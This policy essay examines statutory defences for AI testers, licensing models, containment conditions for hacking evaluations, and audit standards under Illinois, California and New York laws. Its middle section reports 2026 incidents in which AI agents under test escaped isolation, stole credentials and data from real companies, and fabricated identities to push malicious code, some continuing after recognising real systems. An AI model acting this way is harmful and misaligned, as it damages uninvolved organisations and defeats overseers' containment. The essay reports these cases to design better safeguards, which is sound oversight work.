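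The government has been reviewing the Act since 2021. In a 2024 exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Computer Systems*, a minister warned against accidentally creating a loophole for criminals and hostile states, while Lord Clement-Jones complained that ministers had received a working group's conclusions months earlier and done nothing about them. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws. Two months later, Jarvis (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, told Parliament only that the review was ongoing and that the Home Office would give an update "in due course". In its evidence on the cyber security bill, NCC Group, a security company, still listed cybercrime law among the matters Parliament had yet to deal with.

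The worry about a loophole is reasonable, since an intruder caught in a hospital's network could claim to be a researcher. The American policy's conditions are based on conduct, so a person who copied patient records or demanded payment would fail them, whatever they called themselves. Britain could put similar conditions in the 1990 Act and require the defendant to prove they were met.

To avoid the problem by adding computer misuse to the offences in section 112, Britain would also have to change section 111, because the defence applies only to tests of whether technology can create prohibited material. Even then, it would be the wrong model for most security research, because thousands of people look for flaws in software and a minister could not sensibly authorise each one. Naming testers in advance makes sense when only a few organisations need to do the work and the material is harmful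 in itself.

| Protection | Who can use it | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence | Testers authorised by the minister | Listed obscenity, intimate image and child abuse image offences | No effect until ministers make regulations |
| Ofcom and intelligence defences | Those bodies, and people assisting Ofcom | Image-generator offence | Closed to developers and most charities |
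| EU code, Measure 3.5 | Evaluators given access after release | Lawsuits and account closures by signatories | No effect on criminal law |
| Company safe harbours | Researchers who meet the company's terms | Lawsuits by that company, sometimes account closures | The company may judge good faith itself |
| US charging policy | Anyone doing good-faith security research | Federal hacking charges | No effect on lawsuits or state charges |

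### Licensing the place, the project and the person

Britain has long authorised acts that would otherwise be criminal. Causing an animal unnecessary suffering is an offence under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, but that Act does not apply to anything a scientist lawfully does under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. An experiment usually needs three licences from the Home Office to be lawful under the 1986 Act.

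The *establishment licence* covers the place. Its holder must provide suitable facilities and appoint people responsible for the animals' care, including a vet. The *project licence* covers a programme of work for up to five years. Before granting it, the Home Secretary must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits, and consider whether the researchers could use fewer animals or none. The *personal licence* shows that an individual is competent to carry out particular procedures. A scientist with a personal licence still commits an offence by running an experiment that no project licence covers.

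Separate licences let officials act only where something has gone wrong. If one researcher is careless, the Home Office can revoke that person's licence while colleagues continue the project. If a single authorisation covered a whole charity, the minister would have to choose between tolerating a bad tester and stopping every test.

The minister could build the same structure into the testing defence without a new Act, because section 111 allows conditions on each authorisation. The approved place would be a secure room with isolated computers. The project approval would specify which models the organisation may test, for what purpose, how many images it may create and when it must delete them. It could also forbid using a real child's likeness. The personal approval would cover background checks, training and wellbeing support for the tester. Weighing harm against benefit would also be useful,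 since a test that needs 50 images is easier to justify than one that needs 5,000.

An authorisation could cover a programme of work rather than a single experiment, as a project licence does. It could let the IWF test any image model on the British market for two years, within fixed limits. The approvals for the place and the staff would already be in force when a new model appeared, so the charity could start testing it the same day. If each model needed new approvals, it might be on sale before officials had processed the forms, especially as three applications take longer than one.

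Two smaller features of the 1986 Act are also worth copying. A researcher who works without a project licence has a defence if, after making proper enquiries, they reasonably believed that one covered the work. A similar defence would protect a junior tester whose manager had let an authorisation lapse. The Home Secretary must publish information every year about the use of animals in research and lay it before Parliament. An annual report on the testing defence could give the numbers of authorisations, tests, images created and breaches without identifying any tester or revealing how a test worked.

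## Preventing the test itself from causing harm

An authorisation can protect Ines Marek's team from prosecution, but it doesn't help people outside the test whose computers H5 attacks. In 2026, AI models under evaluation broke into the systems of several companies that hadn't agreed to take part, and some of those companies didn't know until someone told them.

These tests measured hacking skill. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers often turn the model's filters off, so the safety of the exercise depends on keeping the simulated network separate from the real internet.

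### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a security company, has run such exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the spring of 2026, some of its test machines had a working internet connection, although the models had been instructed that the machines had none.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking 141,006 past test runs on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own on 21 July. Anthropic also halted its hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models entered the real systems of three organisations. It sent notice to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

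In the worst case, the models took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. The tests also affected people outside those three organisations. Harmful code that one model published ran on 15 real systems, and another model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one. Anthropic warned the registry that had hosted the code, but it doesn't mention telling the owners of the other 14 systems. Anthropic says nobody took the basic precautions of checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live.

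Irregular notified the other developers. OpenAI (2026) says it was notified on 29 July and reports that one of its models had attacked a real website. Meta confirmed in early August that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, the model had altered the internal systems of a company that nobody has named. Meta promised a full retrospective but does not appear to have published one, and it declined to give NPR (2026) more detail.

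Google confirmed only on 18 September, after a press report, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It had seen no need to announce this because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports, without giving a date, Google's statement that Gemini stopped in each case and that the three companies "were made aware". It is good that Gemini stopped, but it had already entered the companies' systems, and public disclosure of failed containment shouldn't depend on how the model behaves afterwards.

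Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a made-up company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, only one of which had that flaw. If Anthropic is right, a better name would have prevented only some of the break-ins, and the real fault was the open internet connection. Irregular partly agrees, attributing most of the problems to its internet access controls. Irregular also says it made sure the affected parties were notified, but doesn't say how many there were or give any dates.

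### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the most damaging test itself. Between 11 and 13 July, *agents* (models that work on their own over many steps) compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other online services.

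Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack and told Hugging Face. It announced this publicly the next day.

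OpenAI could have stopped the test much earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's August technical report. After an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The monitoring had worked in June, but apparently no rule required anyone to act on the alert.

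METR and another research group, Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June falls outside that period, so the main account of it comes from OpenAI, which made the decision. An authorisation should let the investigator choose which period to cover.

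### The UK institute's open connection

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

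AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Before publishing its report, AISI informed GitHub, the platform involved, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions, learned of the incident on 3 August. AISI blames itself for having no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and for not telling the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

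Of the ten runs, one was by OpenAI's model and nine were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which therefore went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs. Irregular puts its own rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tasks and counted different things, but it suggests that deliberately giving models internet access can make such behaviour far more common.

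### What the authorisation should require

After the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification with outside testers. The 2026 cases suggest what these terms should be.

The authorisation should list in writing the systems a model may touch and put everything else out of bounds. The tester should include the same limits in the model's instructions. Before each run, someone should check that no company invented for the test shares a name with a real one, since people register new websites every day.

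The scope should also cover the tasks. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. AISI found that some of its instructions wrongly led agents to believe that there was no permitted solution. A tester should therefore confirm that each task has a permitted solution, or let the model report that it is stuck and stop without penalty. The second option lets testers keep using unsolved tasks, which are good for detecting new capabilities.

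Isolation should be the default, and the authorisation should require someone who didn't build the test environment to try to reach the internet from inside it before every batch of runs, and to record the result. A clause requiring only "an isolated environment" would have changed nothing for Anthropic and Irregular, because both thought the environment was isolated.

Testers can often copy the tools and web pages they need onto machines with no outward connection. AISI, for example, wanted its agents to download tools, and it could have supplied many of them in advance. Irregular reasonably argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. If a test does need a live connection, the official should approve a short list of addresses and block the rest.

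Live monitoring of a hacking test is hard because the test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one of them. An automated monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms. Monitoring where the traffic goes would be simpler, because any connection from a sealed test to an outside address is a breach, regardless of why the model made it. This monitoring is especially important when the Commission has ordered the provider to disable its own logs for an evaluation.

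The stop procedure should name a person with the power to halt the test and the events that require them to use it. Suppose one of Marek's 25 parallel sessions with H5 contacts an unknown address. She should be required to stop all 25, because the same fault probably affects the others. She should restart only after someone outside her team has confirmed the cause and the repair.

A tester with a deadline will be tempted to carry on when a test becomes unsafe. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and Marek has 20 business days. The access decision should therefore pause Marek's deadline whenever she stops for safety, so that she doesn't lose testing time by following the rules.

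The tester should notify the affected party within 24 hours of having good reason to think that a model has entered that party's systems. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. The notice should list what the model took, so that the affected party can change its passwords. EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, but the organisation can't start on the report until it knows about the breach. The tester should also tell the official and every other developer that uses the same environment. A public summary could follow within a month, without naming the victims.

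Dangerous results, such as Marek's notes from the biology test, need as much protection as the model. A hacking test can also leave the tester with a stranger's passwords and data. The tester should encrypt this material, tell the owner it exists, and delete it once investigators no longer need it. The tester should also clean up anything the test leaves behind. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and files on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

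Publishing transcripts can cause similar harm. Anthropic planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one attack and withhold the others to protect the victims. It was also discussing giving METR all the transcripts for an independent review. The authorisation could make this standard, with a vetted investigator receiving the full records and everyone else a redacted account.

The last condition is that the authorised tester and the provider should both be liable to outsiders for any damage the test causes. They could then divide the cost under their own contract. In August The Record described significant questions about legal liability as unanswered. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, while Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A small business that had lost data could spend years finding out whose mistake it was, so victims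 shouldn't have to prove fault. A tester's protection from prosecution should not affect a victim's right to compensation.

Critics usually object that liability without fault drives people out of useful work. A firm of four like Marek's couldn't survive a large claim, and insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing the risk. Since the 1960s, international nuclear law has dealt with a similar problem by making plant operators liable without fault and requiring them to hold insurance, usually up to a limit. An AI testing law could require cover up to a fixed sum and make the provider pay anything above it. If the government ordered the test, it should pay that amount instead.

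### Testing the conditions against the cases

| Condition | Irregular's tests | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Some help, but one model carried on after recognising real systems | Little help; some agents suspected they were out of scope and continued | Probably some help, since agents had no rule on using the internet |
| Isolation, checked beforehand | Would have prevented the break-ins | Not enough; agents got past the controls | Would have prevented the actions |
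| Live monitoring | Could have cut the delay from months to minutes | Raised an alert in June, which staff did not treat as a reason to stop | Would have caught the first action sooner |
| Stop procedure | Useful once someone had noticed | Would probably have prevented the July attack | AISI stopped within an hour of the alert |
| Notice | Little effect until someone had noticed | No change; OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the link | OpenAI would have heard several days earlier |
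| Handling of results | Would have protected stolen data | Would have protected stolen data | Might have removed what later agents reused |
| Insurance and liability | Compensation only | Compensation only | Compensation only |

The conditions would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet, because OpenAI had already isolated them and they used flaws that nobody had known about. A check before the test can find obvious weaknesses, but it can't find one that only the model can discover. For the most capable models, those authorising the test should assume that isolation will fail at some point and rely on a second barrier, run by different people on separate equipment, to cut the connection.

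A written scope is also weak protection by itself. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly set out what was in scope. Yet Irregular had given the models the target's addresses inside the simulation, and a few still targeted the real website. In all four runs against one organisation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Clear instructions are worth including because they take little effort to write, but the official should approve a test only if it would be safe even if the model ignored them.

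The containment rules should apply to anyone who sets a capable model to work on hacking with its safeguards reduced, including the model's developer. OpenAI was testing its own models in the most damaging case of the year, so a law that authorised only outside evaluators would not have applied. Some of the earlier warning signs came from training runs rather than tests. If the rules covered only outside evaluators, developers could run the same exercise under looser rules and would have another reason to keep testing in-house.

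### How banks arrange an attack on themselves

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms, including banks, to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least every three years. Skilled testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating the criminals most likely to target it. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, sets out the procedure.

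The bank first proposes a scope for the test by identifying its critical or important functions, such as payments, and the systems that support them. The authority supervising the test must approve this scope. If an outside supplier runs one of those systems, the bank must arrange for the supplier to take part and remains responsible for the test.

A small *control team*, mostly of the bank's own staff, manages the exercise. The employees who defend the bank's systems don't know a test is under way, because the bank also wants to measure their reaction. The control team assesses the risks before the test starts and keeps reviewing them. Its leader may suspend the test if it threatens the bank, its suppliers or the wider financial sector.

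The testers need professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. An outside team must normally supply at least five references from earlier work of this kind. It needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years' experience each. The testers may not include systems outside the scope without permission. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

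After the test, the testers must restore what they changed. They remove any malicious software, shut down the servers they used to control it, delete the passwords they captured and tell the bank which accounts they compromised.

AI testing could borrow much of this. A control team for H5 might have one member each from Halden, Marek's firm and the AI Office. The three could know when the test was running and have the power to stop it, while the rest of Halden's staff knew nothing about its questions. The insurance rule and a restoration list that someone had to sign would also transfer well.

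The experience requirements would transfer less well. A bank's testers know they are inside a real bank and can lose their careers if they go outside the scope. In an AI test, the attacker is the system being tested. Marek's references show that she is careful, but they reveal little about what H5 will do twelve hours into a task it can't solve.

Copying DORA's use of live systems would be a mistake. DORA requires them because its tests are meant to find out whether a bank's real defences work. A test of H5 measures the attacker, so a simulated target is usually good enough. If a simulation is too crude, the tester could contract with a company willing to serve as the target, which would have its own control team and the power to stop the attack. Some companies might welcome this, since they would learn about their weaknesses from a tester who had promised to clean up afterwards.

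The comparison fails most seriously on consent. A bank agrees the scope of its test, helps to run it and accepts the risk in return for the findings. If H5 gets out and attacks a hospital, the hospital will not have agreed to any of this. It can't suspend the test, because it doesn't know there is one, and its staff will have to treat the attack as real. Hugging Face, for example, spent several days investigating an attacker that turned out to be another company's experiment.

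Restoring a system also requires its owner's consent. A bank lets its testers back in to remove what they left behind, but Marek would have no right to re-enter the hospital's network, even to repair it, and could commit a further offence by trying. Her authorisation should therefore require her to give the hospital a complete list of what H5 did, offer to help, and pay for specialists the hospital chooses.

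## Setting the standard an audit is judged against

After the tests on H5, an auditor may visit Halden to check whether the company follows its containment rules and guards the model's weights. If the law only requires Halden to protect the weights "adequately", the auditor has almost nothing to check against. One auditor might pass Halden because it encrypts its servers, while another might fail it because 300 employees can copy H5. An audit standard should settle such questions in advance, so that competent auditors who examine the same company reach much the same conclusion.

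### What the standard has to contain

Accountants have long worked on this problem. They use an international standard, ISAE 3000, to check claims about things other than past accounts, such as a company's data security. An AI audit needs most of the same elements as these checks.

The *subject matter* is what the auditor examines and the period the audit covers. Halden's controls may look excellent on 31 December because Halden knows the auditor is coming that day. An audit of the whole year also has to check whether they worked in earlier months, such as April.

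*Criteria* are the statements an auditor compares the subject matter against. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and an accountant should turn down a job if its criteria are unsuitable. "Adequate protection" would probably be unsuitable as a criterion, because readers will understand it differently.

The standard should also specify what evidence the auditor needs. Halden's head of security can describe the controls in an hour, but access records are better evidence than that description, and the auditor's own attempt to get past the controls is better still.

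*Materiality* is the test of which errors matter in an audit. Financial auditors often start from a percentage, such as 5% of profit, because a small error rarely changes an investor's mind. Percentages work badly for model weights because a thief needs only one copy. If Halden guards 999 copies of H5 perfectly and leaves one on an open server, a thief can still steal the model.

The *level of assurance* is how confident the auditor must be. *Reasonable* assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor must test enough to state that the company met the criteria. *Limited* assurance takes less work, perhaps interviewing some staff and reading the company's policies. The auditor then makes only the much weaker claim that nothing came to light to suggest a failure.

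Finally, the standard should prescribe the wording of the auditor's conclusion. Otherwise, a company will prefer auditors who write long, balanced reports from which nobody can tell whether the company passed.

### From "adequate protection" to a conclusion

Suppose an auditor has to give reasonable assurance about how Halden protected H5's weights during 2028. Whether the protection was adequate depends on who might try to steal the weights, so the standard must first specify the attackers. Halden's standard covers organised criminals and dishonest staff, which is roughly level 3 on the RAND scale that the EU code's third draft used. A standard for stopping a foreign intelligence service would need much stricter criteria.

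| Criterion | Test | What would be material |
|---|---|---|
| Halden lists every device that holds the weights and updates the list within a day | Search the network for files that match the weights, then compare them with the list | Any complete copy missing from the list |
| Only people approved by two managers can read the weights, and they lose access within one working day of leaving the role | Compare every account's permissions with approvals and staff records | Any unapproved reader; a late removal, if the person could still have copied the weights |
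| Staff respond within 15 minutes when more than 5 gigabytes leaves a server in a day | Send dummy files out at random times, without warning | Any dummy file that nobody notices, but not a single response that takes 20 minutes |
| A hired team with an ordinary engineer's account can't copy the weights in four weeks | Watch the team's attempt and read its logs | Any success |

If the auditor sends 60 dummy files during the year and staff notice all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than about 5% of such files. That is decent evidence, but it can't show that staff would catch every thief.

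Precise criteria can also leave a gap. If H5's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief who took 4.9 gigabytes a day would have the whole model in about 205 days without triggering the alert, and Halden would still meet the third criterion every day. With a monthly cap of 20 gigabytes, the theft would take more than four years. This is a good reason to have someone who thinks like a thief review the criteria before anyone adopts them.

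The auditor could then reach one of three conclusions:

- *Unqualified*: Halden met the criteria in all material respects throughout 2028.
- *Qualified*: Halden met the criteria, except that a contractor could still read the weights for six weeks after finishing work in March.
- *Adverse*: Halden did not meet the criteria, because the auditor found a complete copy on an unlisted server and staff missed a third of the dummy files.

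If Halden refused to let the auditor into one of its data centres, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on the weights stored there. A qualified pass would be too lenient, since Halden might have refused in order to hide something.

### Illinois: the developer writes most of the criteria

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to a *large frontier developer*. This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The calculation threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

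The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. This document describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or the developer losing control of a model. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it supplies most of the criteria for its own audit.

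The Act doesn't direct any state agency to fill the gap. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, the first part of that phrase usually means the standards for auditing financial statements, which cover how to plan an audit and collect evidence, but not how quickly someone should answer a security alert. The Act also doesn't set a level of assurance, so two auditors could both report that a developer had "substantially complied", one after a fortnight of interviews and the other after six months of testing.

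The rules on evidence give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but they let the developer restrict note-taking and copying to protect secrets. An auditor who can't keep notes can't easily document the evidence, as auditing standards normally require, or defend the conclusion a year later. A better rule would let the auditor keep full working papers on a computer that stays at the developer's office.

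The audit also leaves things out. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, so the auditor need not check whether the developer met it. Oddly, a federal law can stand in for the Illinois Act only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well. (The White House accord's audit pledge is unlikely to qualify, because it imposes no requirement at all.)

The rules on reporting are stronger. The auditor must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, list the people who did the audit, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

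Even the Attorney General can request only a redacted copy, although another section seems to assume that officials might hold the full version. Companies will want to redact the weaknesses an attacker could use, which are also what the state most needs to know about. The legislature should give a few officials the right to read the full version.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. An adverse audit carries no penalty of its own, but a published finding that a company broke its framework would give the Attorney General most of the evidence needed for a case.

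### California: an optional audit with a modest reward

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, started as a very different bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, so someone injured by a careless developer's certified model would have lost in court. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators replaced the immunity with a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning a court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. They later removed the presumption too.

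Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems about right, since a careful audit is some evidence of care. But the wording is slightly off because it refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. A developer that failed its audit could try to cite it, although the other side would presumably tell the court the result.

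The law does not require any developer to be audited, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". The law creates a status for auditors that is separate from the registry under AB 1405. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can become an *independent verification organisation*, a body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk.

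The state has largely left the criteria to these organisations. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers them when it decides whether to recognise the applicant. An earlier version of the bill had a new state commission write both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Legislators dropped the commission. The agency must still hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies to identify standards.

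Competition between methods could help a young field find good ones, but a developer that can choose among several recognised organisations will be tempted by the one with the easiest benchmarks. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, but it doesn't have to publish the results for any company, so outsiders would struggle to spot an organisation that passes every company.

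### New York: a framework with no auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that legislators removed an audit requirement before they passed the original bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to California's earlier transparency law. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

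The replacement text, bill S 8828 of the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds and maximum penalties as Illinois. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, which would give an auditor more information than the Illinois wording. They must also publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they may lawfully report that none did.

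An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably require developers to publish more about their controls. Using this power to compel audits would be risky, because a court might note that the legislature had removed an audit duty.

Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed to put it back in May 2026. Under his bill, S 10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), an outside verifier would check every year whether a developer had followed its framework and whether its redactions and public statements were justified. The verifier would also identify where the framework was too unclear to check. The state office would accredit verifiers, decide what access they get, and set the minimum contents of their reports. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. This is a better audit clause than the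 one Illinois passed, but FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee, without a vote.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Auditors that seek state recognition | Mainly developers above the same thresholds as in Illinois |
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
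| Who writes the criteria | The developer, within ten required topics | Each auditor proposes its own; the agency decides whom to recognise | No audit criteria; the developer writes its framework |
| What the public sees | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | The agency's requirements for auditors | Framework and a report on each new model |
| Legal effect | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |

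### Proposed levels of assurance for frontier AI

None of these laws specifies how thoroughly an auditor must investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale for this, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the better outside assessments that companies already commission. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and it might be strong enough to support a treaty between governments. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a general baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels depend partly on tools and methods that don't exist yet.

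The accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance deals with deception much less directly. Financial auditors are supposed to be sceptical, but they rely heavily on a company's records and aren't expected to uncover every clever fraud, such as the one at PIP. For H5, a low-level audit might accept Halden's list of devices that hold the weights, whereas a high-level one would search for copies Halden had left off the list.

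The scale measures the quality of the audit, so a company could fail a Level 3 audit or easily pass a Level 1 audit. Companies will probably blur this distinction in their marketing. A regulator that adopted the levels should forbid a company from advertising its level without the auditor's conclusion beside it. It should also specify the access, minimum time and tests that each level requires. Otherwise, an auditor could describe two weeks of interviews as Level 2.

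Standards bodies have concentrated on how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. European standards bodies have drafted a quality management standard, prEN 18286, for providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which is a different category from general-purpose models.

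These standards could help an Illinois auditor check whether Halden has assigned responsibility for security and reviews its risks regularly. But a company could follow an orderly process and still make a poor decision, such as leaving H5's weights open to 300 people, so a frontier audit also needs specific criteria.

### What platform audits have shown

The EU already requires audits of technology companies against vague duties. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how to conduct these audits.

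The auditor has to reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance. The regulation requires the auditor to analyse the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, set a materiality threshold, and choose methods that suit the duty. These methods include checking internal controls, analysing data and testing the platform's systems, such as the algorithms that recommend videos.

Each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but could do better. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that broke one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that broke twenty duties. Readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell them apart, so an AI standard would do better without an overall grade.

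The criteria caused more trouble than the grades. For example, the DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, but it doesn't define either word. The regulation requires each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose a platform aims to answer 90% of reports within a week. The auditor can easily measure whether it meets that target, but whether a week is "timely" is a legal question.

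In the first audits, published in late 2024, auditors repeatedly noted that the law left important terms undefined and that they had relied on the platforms' own definitions or benchmarks. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since an accounting firm doesn't want to clear a client that the Commission might then fine, but it left readers with the least information about the most disputed conduct. Some platforms also rejected their auditors' reading of the law in the replies they had to publish.

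The audits were still useful because they produced negative findings against large, well-advised companies and published the platforms' definitions, so critics could challenge them. They worked best on duties that auditors could check factually, such as whether a report contained the required figures. They helped much less in assessing whether a platform had reduced broad risks to society, which is closer to what frontier AI auditors have to judge.

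An AI regulator could avoid some of this by publishing how it interprets the main terms before the first audit and answering auditors' questions in public. If a term is still unclear, the auditor should report what the company did, which definition the auditor used, and whether a stricter one would have changed the conclusion. The auditor should do the same for matters under investigation, because it can state the facts without predicting the regulator's decision.

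### Does auditing a company's own policy reward weak policies?

Suppose Halden promises in its framework to have someone answer every security alert within 15 minutes, and meets that deadline for 99% of them. Its rival Corvane promises only to take "reasonable steps" to monitor its servers, and usually looks at the alerts the next morning. An Illinois auditor could report deviations at Halden and none at Corvane, although Halden is much safer. Halden might also owe a penalty for breaking its framework, so its lawyers would tell it to promise less next year.

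In practice a few things limit the damage. Materiality should protect Halden from a harsh report over a few slow responses. An auditor who took the accountants' rules on criteria seriously might refuse to judge Corvane against "reasonable steps". The Illinois Act also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Halden couldn't quietly weaken its promise. (The auditor should hold Halden to the old promise until the day it changed.)

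But a policy can be clear and still weak. If Corvane promised to review its alerts once a month and did so, an auditor could easily confirm it. Publicity might shame Corvane into doing better, as long as customers and journalists read the framework as well as the auditor's conclusion. Relying on that seems optimistic, so the objection largely succeeds against an audit that checks only the company's own promises.

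The usual reply is that it would be worse for regulators to set the criteria now, because the criteria would become difficult to change before anyone knew which ones mattered. The hacking incidents of 2026 support this. A standard written that spring might well have required an "isolated environment" for dangerous tests, and that wording would not have prevented the break-ins. Companies could have passed the audit and then resisted changes to controls they had just paid to certify.

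However, some criteria will probably still make sense in five years, such as removing a former employee's access, knowing where every copy of the weights is, and requiring someone to stop a test after a serious alert. The argument about hardening is much stronger for the choice of dangerous-capability tests, or for the score at which a model becomes too risky to release, so it supports keeping the fixed part short rather than omitting it.

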